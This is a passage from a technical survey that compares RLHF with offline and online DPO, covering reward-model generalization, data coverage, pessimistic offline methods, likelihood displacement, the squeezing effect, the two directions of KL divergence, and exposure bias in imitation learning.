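The sum runs over every way of finishing the response. A reward model only has to represent $r$, but a policy has to represent $Q$, which can be far more complicated even when $r$ is simple. The theorem's one-to-one match between rewards and policies doesn't make them equally easy to learn.

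Suppose neural networks learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. A reward model fitted to the pairs will then tend to be simple, and reinforcement learning will find a good policy for it. Together, these steps search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches all policies using the same limited data. The gain would come from this narrower search. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF is equivalent to fitting a policy directly within the smaller set, provided that the available policies include the optimal one for each simple reward. The theorem does not show that real reward models are simple enough for the restriction to help.

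There is some evidence that verifiers are easier to learn than policies. When Swamy and colleagues chose the best of several summaries by a 6.9-billion-parameter policy, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. Larger reward models didn't help the 1.4-billion-parameter policy either. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) summarizes a related theoretical result about learning from experts who solve the same task in different ways. With $n$ examples, the shortfall of a policy that imitates these experts shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, while a verifier's error can shrink like $1/n$. A hundred times as much data would cut the first bound tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

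Models can also learn from their own judgements, but they don't always judge well enough for this to help. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) used a model's own pairwise comparisons to train its writing, and the trained model's win rate over the starting model rose with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. But in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its own responses had limited success, and the resulting judge did not improve the policy.

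If the account is right, online training should lose its advantage where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which leave almost nothing to plan. A round of online DPO added only 1.3 points to the offline result. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which roughly measures how many words of a summary appear in the same order in a hidden human-written one. Anyone who could judge that perfectly would need to know the hidden text, and so could copy it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a round of online DPO 0.352 and a second pass of offline DPO 0.358.

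Both predictions came true, but other explanations fit the results too. Two-word outputs leave fewer possible responses for a dataset to miss and fewer steps at which errors can accumulate. With ROUGE-L, a reward model without access to the hidden summary is likely to score outputs inaccurately, and inaccurate scores would help little under almost any theory.

The first version of the paper also reports that the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as the amount of preference data decreased. Under the account, the gap should vanish with unlimited data. Swamy and colleagues conclude that there is far too little data available to determine the best policy for summarization. They may be right, but a prediction about unlimited data is hard to test.

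### When the reward model is the weaker link

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the available models can represent the right answer. They assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, and compare the policies from RLHF and DPO by their true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward models can represent the true reward | Reward models cannot |
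|---|---|---|
| Policies can represent the optimum | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good and can be better |
| Policies cannot | RLHF is at least as good and can be better | Either can win |

The lower-left case resembles Swamy's account in that the reward is easy to represent and the policy isn't. But Shi and colleagues prove that even online DPO may fail to improve on offline DPO there, because its loss still differs from the RLHF objective. Swamy's gains came from the DPO loss, so this case doesn't readily explain them. In the lower-right case, if the reward models and policies match as in Swamy's theorem, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

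Shi and colleagues' analysis of limited data is closer to Swamy's argument. They construct a task with two-token responses in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit that sparsity. In DPO, the probability of the first token also depends on what the second token might be, and therefore on many features. With $n$ comparisons, the reward model's squared error can fall to about $k \ln d / n$, but DPO's is at least about $d/n$ once $n$ is large.

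Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which 4.2–7.5% of a reward model's features mattered. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, $k \ln d$ is about 345, so, ignoring constants, the reward model would need roughly a third as much data as DPO. But that rate requires an estimator that directly limits the number of features, which is generally hard to compute. The proven rate for a method that is practical to compute is only $\sqrt{k \ln d / n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes for which the lower bound on DPO holds. So the theorem shows that an advantage is possible, but not that ordinary reward-model training achieves it.

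Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, agreed with the theory. Another model supplied the true reward for harmlessness. RLHF did better when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, and DPO did better when they weakened the reward model instead. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, explicit reward models beat DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer. Swamy's account therefore needs qualifying, because training a separate reward model helps only if that model is good enough.

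### A model can judge without learning to write

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) challenge a different part of the argument. Swamy and colleagues say implicit rewards generalize less well because the policy must learn something as complex as writing the answers. Razin and colleagues prove that the policy does not have to learn this. An implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.3, that limit is about 20, so a model that produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts could learn to rank answers perfectly and still produce a correct one only about 20 times in a billion.

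They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model with an implicit reward told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, but it generated no correct routes.

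Razin and colleagues attribute the difference in generalization to how much each kind of reward model depends on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens, so training on one response may not raise the score of a paraphrase and can even lower it. In a simple test, models learned to prefer four statements of agreement to four of disagreement. On paraphrases of those statements, explicit reward models were always right, while implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

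With ordinary chat data and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, the difference was smaller. Explicit reward models were 75.2% accurate on new examples, compared with 64.6% for implicit ones. When the responses were paraphrased or translated, the accuracies were 66.5% and 60.2%. But explicit reward models don't generalize better to every kind of unfamiliar data. On mathematics and code, the implicit ones were more accurate, 72.0% to 62.1%.

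This suggests another possible source of the gain, since offline DPO may fail to carry a preference over from the dataset's wording to the model's own. If the policy writes new responses and an explicit reward model ranks them, training acts directly on the policy's own wording. The samples would add no information about human preferences, but they would pass on the reward model's better generalization from the pairs. Razin and colleagues suggest that reliance on wording may contribute to the gap between DPO and RLHF, but their experiments measure the accuracy of reward models, not the quality of policies trained with them. They also accept that the generation–verification gap may still affect those policies.

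### When fresh samples get new labels

The gain is puzzling only if the labels for fresh samples derive from the original pairs and online and offline training start from the same model. In Guo's online DPO, the language model used as a judge added information of its own. In Lanchantin's chat experiments, the reward model supplied outside information, and only the online and semi-online policies kept receiving its scores on new responses. The large gap on AlpacaEval therefore does not conflict with the data-processing inequality. Shi's theoretical version of online DPO also receives true preference labels for its fresh samples.

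A gain from new labels is much less surprising. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it trivial that collecting additional data during online fine-tuning improves performance. Still, the value of the labels depends on which model wrote the labelled responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* compared three judges built from the same 32-billion-parameter model with the same training method. The judge trained on responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter policy itself produced a better policy than the judges trained on responses from a weaker Llama model or a stronger Qwen model. This evidence comes from mathematical reasoning, so it bears only indirectly on human preferences.

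## What happens to responses the dataset never shows?

A preference dataset contains a tiny fraction of the responses a model could write. Training on those responses still changes the probabilities of all the others, because the probabilities must sum to one. *Coverage* is the extent to which the data include the responses a policy might produce. When coverage is poor, offline and online training can produce very different policies from the same comparisons.

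### Three responses and one comparison

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The dataset compares only A with B, and A always wins.

The DPO loss depends on the margin $\beta\,\Delta_\theta(A) - \beta\,\Delta_\theta(B)$. As the probability of B approaches zero, the margin grows without limit and the loss approaches zero, regardless of which responses gain the probability B loses. A policy that gives A 99% and C 1% therefore fits the data as well as one that gives A 1% and C 99%.

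This can happen even when raters disagree. Suppose A is worth one point more than B, so that raters prefer it 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the DPO loss is lowest when A is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as B. That fixes the ratio of A to B, but C can still have any probability below 1.

RLHF with the same $\beta$ has a single solution: the reference probabilities, multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled.

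| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| DPO, A always wins | Any share above 0 | 0 | The rest |
| RLHF, rewards of 1, 0 and 0 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| RLHF, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.76 |

The RLHF objective determines C's probability because it averages over everything the policy might write, including C. But the dataset has no comparisons involving C, so the reward model extrapolates its score from other responses. If the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 2, as in the last row, C gets about three quarters of the probability. Fresh samples therefore help only to the extent that the reward model extrapolates well.

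In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) present a similar example in which the reference model gives C zero probability. RLHF then never produces C, because the KL penalty would be infinite, but the DPO loss still allows any split of probability between A and C.

Which of DPO's many solutions training reaches depends on the model. In the simplest case, each response has its own adjustable score, and plain gradient descent raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. With the 73% labels, training then ends with probabilities of about 0.76 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.14 for C, which is harmless. But in a real network, different responses share parameters, so an update for A and B also changes C's score and may raise it.

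### How much must the data cover?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove what each approach needs when the reference model supplies the responses in the dataset. Offline DPO needs *global coverage*, which means that for some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$, every possible policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}.$$

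Since a policy could put all its probability on one response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. In the example, the rarest response has a probability of 0.2, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 5. A language model has so many possible responses that $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be extremely large.

RLHF needs the same bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. If every reward score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$, so policies further away don't matter. Let $C_{\text{loc}}$ be the constant for this smaller set and $\varepsilon$ the mean squared error of the learned reward on the data. The learned policy's shortfall from the best policy is then at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$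 for RLHF. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee, even if its implicit reward is almost exactly right on the data.

RLHF's advantage depends on bounded rewards. Developers can clip or normalize the scores of an explicit reward model, whereas DPO's implicit reward is a logarithm of a probability ratio and has no natural limit. Song and colleagues also warn that $C_{\text{loc}}$ can be very large. For example, a policy could raise the probability of one response from one in ten billion to 1%, making it 100 million times as likely, while adding less than 0.2 nats of KL divergence.

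Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), a fix motivated by their theory, applies the DPO loss to the offline pairs. It also samples fresh responses from the current policy to estimate and penalize the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. Nobody labels or scores these responses.

HyPO outperformed DPO on the summarization task that Swamy and colleagues later used. A 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. The win rates for a 1.4-billion-parameter model were 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO. In a chat experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-corrected AlpacaEval score of 30.7 with HyPO and 28.4 with DPO. DPO also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it nearly unchanged at 8.09.

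HyPO's fresh samples carried no judgements of quality, so its gain over DPO must come from restraining the policy on text it writes itself. But Song and colleagues did not compare the methods at equal KL divergence, so a stronger penalty in ordinary DPO might have achieved some of the same gain. HyPO also remained behind PPO, which they take as a sign that coverage doesn't explain the whole benefit of online training.

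### How each round can improve the next

Coverage changes when the policy generates its own data, though Song and colleagues treat it as fixed. Suppose the best response to a prompt has a probability of 0.001. About one in 500 pairs sampled from the reference model will include it. If the first round of training raises its probability to 0.1, nearly one in five pairs sampled from the updated policy will include it.

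Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that this feedback can make learning much faster. They study online DPO that draws a new batch of pairs each round. If the batch is large enough, then with high probability the next policy lies in a smaller region around the target. Coverage is better there, so the next batch is more informative.

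Let $C$ measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, $R$ how far away the target may be, and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error in the policy's parameters. Leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

$$n_{\text{offline}} \gtrsim \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{on-policy}} \lesssim \max\!\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

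With $C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline training needs about a million comparisons and on-policy training about 39,000. Both need roughly $C$ comparisons before they learn anything useful. After that, poor coverage multiplies the number of comparisons offline training needs to reach high precision, while in on-policy training coverage and precision add to the number separately.

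The proof assumes that policies have a simple linear form and that a judge labels every fresh pair according to true human preferences. These labels give the on-policy learner new information, which Tang's online policy did not have. The theory therefore applies more directly to training with fresh human labels or a very good AI judge than to the puzzle of the previous section.

Good coverage seems to matter more than fresh samples from the current policy. Kim and colleagues describe a sampler that draws half its data from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, designed in advance to cover every direction in which responses can differ. In theory, it needs only two rounds, no matter how poor the initial coverage is. But someone would have to compute that distribution for every prompt, which is hardly practical for a language model.

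Their experiments are a cleaner test of refreshing. A small Pythia model learned to summarize over five rounds, with a reward model labelling each new batch. The control used the same loss and labeller but trained for five epochs on the first round's pairs, a fixed set of the model's own samples. The refreshed version kept improving, while the control levelled off early and got worse after the first epoch. On chat, three rounds of on-policy DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate from 32.0% to 45.4%, compared with 41.3% after three epochs of off-policy DPO. Off-policy training did slightly better on a few other benchmarks, including ARC (science questions) and TruthfulQA.

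### Offline repairs

An offline method can't find out how good an unseen response is, but it can avoid assuming the response is good. Researchers call methods that do this *pessimistic*. These methods aim for a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, even if the data leave out other responses.

In the three-response example, suppose half the responses in the data are A and half are B. A policy's coverage coefficient is the sum of $\pi(y)^2/\pi_{\text{data}}(y)$. For a policy that produces A 90% of the time and B 10%, the coefficient is $0.81/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 = 1.64$, close to the ideal value of 1. For any policy that produces C, it is infinite. A pessimistic method can be guaranteed to do nearly as well as the first policy, while ordinary DPO's guarantee fails because some other policy might produce C.

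Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO assume that developers know the distribution behind the data. That is rarely true of public datasets, whose responses often come from proprietary models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption with a method called PEPO. It splits the preference pairs into several parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. To generate text, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies assigns to it, apart from a correction term, and then rescales these probabilities.

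Suppose two policies agree about A and B but not about C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Second policy | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lowest of the two, rescaled | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Averaging would have given C a probability of 0.20. Taking the minimum works here because the data don't determine C's probability, so the two policies differ on it. But the policies start from the same model, and if they share a mistaken preference for C, taking the minimum won't remove it.

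In tests with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models, ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then declined. PEPO with two or three policies levelled off instead. With each method at its best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, while the better of two earlier pessimistic methods won 70.7% and 82.8%.

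The formal guarantee is less impressive than these results because it covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, and it needs an amount of data that grows with the square of the number of possible responses. Barla and colleagues show that caution improves offline training, but they don't compare PEPO with online DPO, so we can't tell from their results how much of the advantage of online training caution recovers.

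### Where the probability of a rejected response goes

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as the rejected one, as it did in Tang's experiment. Song and colleagues show that this can be correct. In a simplified version of their example, a poor, a middling and an excellent response have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference model finds them equally likely. The data include comparisons only between the first two. A linear model of quality will predict that the excellent response is better still. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probability of the middling response should then fall from 0.33 to 0.12, even though it has the higher reward in every recorded comparison, while that of the excellent response rises to 0.87.

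They confirmed this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. With both DPO and online reinforcement learning, training on pairs from the first 50 lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses and raised that of the best response, which the data never included. When the responses shared no features, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses, good or bad. Plain gradient descent on independent scores should have lowered it, as in the three-response example, so the increase presumably depends on details of the optimizer or the policy.

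Extrapolation can also have the opposite of the intended effect. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), an earlier paper by Razin and colleagues, studies *likelihood displacement*, in which the probability of chosen responses falls during DPO. In the worst cases, that probability moves to responses with the opposite meaning, so a model being trained to refuse unsafe requests may refuse less often.

The danger is greatest when the chosen and rejected responses are similar. If both are refusals with slightly different wording, lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other, and some of the lost probability may go to compliance. The paper derives a score for this similarity from the model's internal representations. Removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the loss of refusals.

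A different problem arises when the rejected response is one the model would hardly ever write. To choose a token, a language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If a training step of size $\eta$ pushes down token $l$, the scores $z$ change by

$$\Delta z_l = -\eta\,(1 - p_l), \qquad \Delta z_j = +\eta\, p_j \ \text{ for every other token } j,$$

where $p$ is the current probability. The likeliest tokens thus get the biggest boost. The table shows the result of one exaggerated step with $\eta = 1$.

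| Token | Before | After pushing down S | After pushing down P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.600 | 0.689 | 0.448 |
| Q | 0.250 | 0.202 | 0.358 |
| R | 0.149 | 0.109 | 0.193 |
| S | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

Token S already had almost no probability, but pushing it down still made P more likely and Q and R less likely. A good response that needs Q at this point has therefore become less likely too. Ren and Sutherland named this the *squeezing effect*, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to help explain the odd results of off-policy DPO.

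In the three-response example, the pushes on A and B cancelled out for C. In a language model, they cancel only up to the first token where the two responses differ. After that, the responses are in different states, and training pushes down each further token of the rejected response without pushing up any other token in the same state.

DPO's weighting of pairs offers limited protection. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, however implausible its rejected response. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, traces the squeezing effect to such "easy negatives". It finds that even when the loss on a pair is already small, the weight often stays too large to suppress the update from the rejected response.

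Sampling from the current policy should make squeezing milder. The policy seldom samples tokens like S, so training mostly pushes down tokens that have substantial probability. As the last column of the table shows, pushing down P flattens the distribution instead of sharpening it. If probability still moves to a bad response, a later batch can correct it.

The case for using a model's own samples is weaker when it comes to likelihood displacement. Two samples from one model may well be more alike than samples from two different models, which should make displacement worse. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports results that fit this concern. In an artificial task with pairs sampled from the reference model, training on a few prompts made the chosen responses more likely, but training on many prompts made both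 responses less likely. DPO also made both responses less likely in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on UltraFeedback, where the two responses often came from models of different ability, the chosen responses became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to more distinct pairs and a larger model, though their experiment doesn't separate the two. So using the model's own samples doesn't prevent displacement, and the main protection is that online training can correct it later.

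### When fresh samples matter most

Tajwar and colleagues also tested when on-policy sampling helps. They varied how many responses the policy generated before training on them. In larger batches, the later updates used older samples. They kept the size of each update step and the source of the rewards the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of sample age well.

The first experiment used an artificial task in which a policy chose ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100 and received the true reward. In one version, the highest rewards went to tokens that the reference model rarely chose, and in the other, to tokens it already favoured. More recent samples helped in both versions, but old samples did much less harm in the second.

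Next, they trained language models on three tasks about response length, using a reward model fitted to preference pairs:

| Task | Best responses | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum length | As short as possible, so rare at the start | Similar to the reference model's output | Faster learning and shorter responses |
| Typical length | Near the average of 203, so common at the start | Similar to the reference model's output | Little difference |
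| Skewed data | As short as possible | 95% artificially shortened | Larger advantage than in the minimum-length task |

Two other training methods showed the same pattern, apart from some instability. Fresher samples also gave higher rewards when a Pythia model trained on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, with a separate model judging responses in place of humans. On-policy sampling therefore seems to matter most when the best responses are rare under the starting model. The length tasks are artificial and the Pythia model was small, so the size of the effect may differ in a current chatbot.

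Reusing a sample did less harm than using an old one. PPO performed about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, probably because its clipping limits the influence of samples that no longer match the policy. A method that imitated the best of several samples benefited from a second update, but too many updates kept it close to its old outputs.

Pushing down the probability of bad responses helped under similar conditions. In purely offline training, DPO clearly beat imitation of the chosen responses on the minimum-length and skewed tasks, but not on the typical-length task. It also beat imitation on AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. In the artificial token task, an imitation method with an added push-down term performed nearly as well as IPO. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the two parts of the DPO update and suggests that pushing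 down contributes to DPO's better generalization, because pushing down most clearly affected out-of-distribution cases late in training.

Online DPO, which combines fresh samples with a push-down loss, learned faster than offline DPO, PPO and on-policy imitation on the minimum-length and skewed tasks, and ended with better policies. All the methods did about equally well on the typical-length task.

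### Two directions of KL divergence

Tajwar and colleagues explain these results with the two directions in which one can measure KL divergence. Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal policy from the RLHF formula. Substituting that formula into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy, RLHF minimizes the *reverse* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is an average over the policy's own responses. Imitating good responses from a fixed dataset instead minimizes a *forward* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which is an average over the target's responses.

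Forward KL is *mode-covering*. It heavily penalizes a policy that gives almost no probability to a response the target often produces, so the policy spreads out to include every good response. Reverse KL is *mode-seeking*. It heavily penalizes responses the target would almost never produce, but the policy can concentrate on some good responses and give little probability to others.

The difference appears even when the policy could match the target perfectly. In the example below, responses D and E are equally good and F is bad. The last two columns give the change in log-probability from a small update, per unit of step size and before normalization.

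| Response | Current policy | Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.36 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.35 | +0.23 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.59 |

Forward KL raises the probability of E more, because E is further below its target. Reverse KL raises D more, because the policy already produces D more often, and it lowers F more than forward KL does. With enough training, both would reach the target in this simple case. But developers usually stop before then, and by that point reverse KL may have moved much more probability than forward KL from bad responses to at least one good one.

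Offline DPO does not minimize reverse KL exactly, but Tajwar and colleagues show that it is still mode-seeking, because the probability it takes from rejected responses goes disproportionately to responses that are already likely. The squeezing effect follows from the same arithmetic. This shift in probability speeds up learning if the most likely responses are good, and does damage if they are not.

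### Does coverage explain why order matters?

Coverage theory has trouble explaining Tang's finding that shuffling the saved data from an online run usually removed most of the run's benefit. Song's theorems concern which responses the data include, and shuffling doesn't change that, so they predict no difference. Kim's theory describes coverage improving from round to round, but it doesn't predict an effect of order either. In its linear setting, the DPO loss has a single minimum, so a learner that pooled all the batches and minimized the loss would reach the same policy regardless of their order.

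However, the order of examples can matter for gradient descent on a real network, plausibly because training pushes against rejected responses. Squeezing is worst when the policy would hardly ever write the rejected response, as is the case for many rejected responses early in a shuffled run. By the time the policy would produce such responses itself, training may already have used the labels that would have corrected it.

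Two of Tang's other results support this explanation. Shuffled data did about as well as live data when training only imitated the better response, without pushing the worse one down. The harm from shuffling also shrank quickly with model size on two of three tasks, which fits Tajwar's suggestion that larger models can make a rejected response less likely without doing the same to the chosen one. The Chatbot Arena result fits the coverage account better, because shuffled training came close to online training there even with a loss that pushes rejected responses down. A more direct test would repeat the shuffled runs while weakening only the push against improbable rejected responses.

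## Must a model see its own mistakes to learn to recover from them?

Coverage theory treats a response as a single item that the data either include or leave out. But a language model writes one token at a time, so an early mistake changes the text it has to continue. If its training examples contain no such mistakes, it gets no practice at continuing from them. *Exposure bias* is this mismatch between training, where the model continues correct text, and use, where it continues its own.

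### How one mistake leads to others

The theory comes from *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns a task by copying an expert's actions. Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver, almost all of which show the middle of the lane. If the program drifts to one side, it sees a view missing from its training data, so it may steer badly again and drift further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound this way and derived a bound on the total error that grows with the square of the task's length.

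To see where the square comes from, take a task of $T$ steps in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the learner departs from the expert in a state the expert would visit. Until its first mistake, the learner is still in such states, so the chance of making the first mistake at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$ on average. In the worst case, every step from then on goes wrong, at a cost of at most $T$. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

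$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ the learner and $\pi^*$ the expert.

The table shows how many steps go wrong on average in two extreme cases. If mistakes can't be repaired, step $t$ goes wrong if any of the first $t$ steps contains a mistake, which has probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. If the policy recovers at once, only the step with the mistake goes wrong.

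| Error rate per step | Steps in the task | Spoiled steps, no recovery | Spoiled steps, instant recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 19 | 0.2 |

At the lower error rate, doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the damage without recovery, but only doubles it with recovery.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a way to teach recovery called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The policy first trains on the expert's demonstrations. Then it performs the task itself, and the expert labels every state it reached, including those it reached by mistake, with the action the expert would have taken there. The policy retrains on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

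For the matching bound, let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate in states that the *learner* visits. Let $u$ be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine that the learner performs the first few steps of a task and the expert does the rest. Giving the learner one more step adds at most $u$ times its chance of a mistake at that step. Repeating this until the learner performs all $T$ steps gives

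$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon.$$

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the added cost grows only in proportion to $T$. With $u = 5$, an error rate of 1% adds at most 5 to the cost of a 100-step task. But if mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, which makes the bound quadratic again. The full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

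DAgger worked well in two video games. In a kart race on a track without barriers, a policy that only imitated a human player kept falling off, however many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The imitating policy often got stuck right beside an obstacle, and more demonstrations didn't help because the expert was never in that position. DAgger added the positions where the policy got stuck to the training data, and the policy learned to get out of them.

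A third experiment was closer to writing text. A program read handwritten words letter by letter and used its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for DAgger and 82% for a version that ignored the previous letter. DAgger's gain was much smaller than in the games, probably because the program could always see the next letter and so could recover from a wrong guess.

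### From steering to text

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, applied the idea to text generators, which normally learn to predict each token from the correct tokens before it. Scheduled sampling randomly replaces some of those correct tokens with the network's own predictions, and does so more often as training goes on.

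In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1. A network trained only on its own predictions from the start scored 49.7. Bengio and colleagues also tried replacing the network's predictions with random tokens, which raised CIDEr to 90.9, more than half of scheduled sampling's gain. On BLEU-4, a measure of overlap in short word sequences, random tokens produced less than a quarter of the gain. Training on disturbed input therefore helped somewhat even when the errors were not the network's own.

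*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used the name "exposure bias" and identified a flaw in scheduled sampling. DAgger's expert chooses a new action for each state the learner reaches, but scheduled sampling keeps the original text as the target. If the correct sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the correct sentence, so training teaches the network to write "walk" twice.

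Computing the best next word after any possible text is generally intractable, so Ranzato and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of an expert who could supply that word. Their method, MIXER, starts with a conventionally trained network, gradually lets it write more of the text itself, and scores the whole result by its overlap with a human-written reference. MIXER beat the alternatives on summarization, translation and captioning. But it also trained directly on the measure used in the evaluation, so the gain may not come only from reducing exposure bias.

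A reward model in RLHF makes up for the missing expert in the same way. It can score a response that contains a mistake, even though nobody has demonstrated how to continue from that mistake.

### Do language models need this practice?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, doubted that exposure bias does much harm in text. They trained a transformer language model on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue openings from real articles and openings it had written itself. If errors accumulate, the continuations of its own openings should be worse, and the gap should widen as the openings get longer.

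The difference between continuing real openings and continuing the model's own was about 1% or less on several automatic measures of quality and diversity, and it did not grow with the length of the opening, even at 100 tokens. Human raters also saw little difference. After 60-token openings, they rated the quality of the continuations 3.61 out of 5 with real text and 3.59 with the model's own, and consistency with the opening 3.93 and 3.80. Shuffling the words of real openings had a larger effect, lowering BLEU by about 6–9%, but the loss shrank as the model wrote more, which He et al. call self-recovery.

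These tests measure whether the text still reads like Wikipedia, not whether it is true. In one sample, the model continued its own biography of an air force officer by saying he worked at "Moth City" and flew Japanese fighters after the war. A model can recover its fluency after an error and still build on the false statement. He and colleagues also point out that a model that completely ignored the preceding text would easily pass their tests. Other researchers have found more harm. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) cites work that measured errors accumulating in generated text and a study that linked exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation.

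The quadratic bound itself may also be too pessimistic. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the standard SFT loss. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and the learner chooses among a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the expert. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's shortfall in total reward is at most

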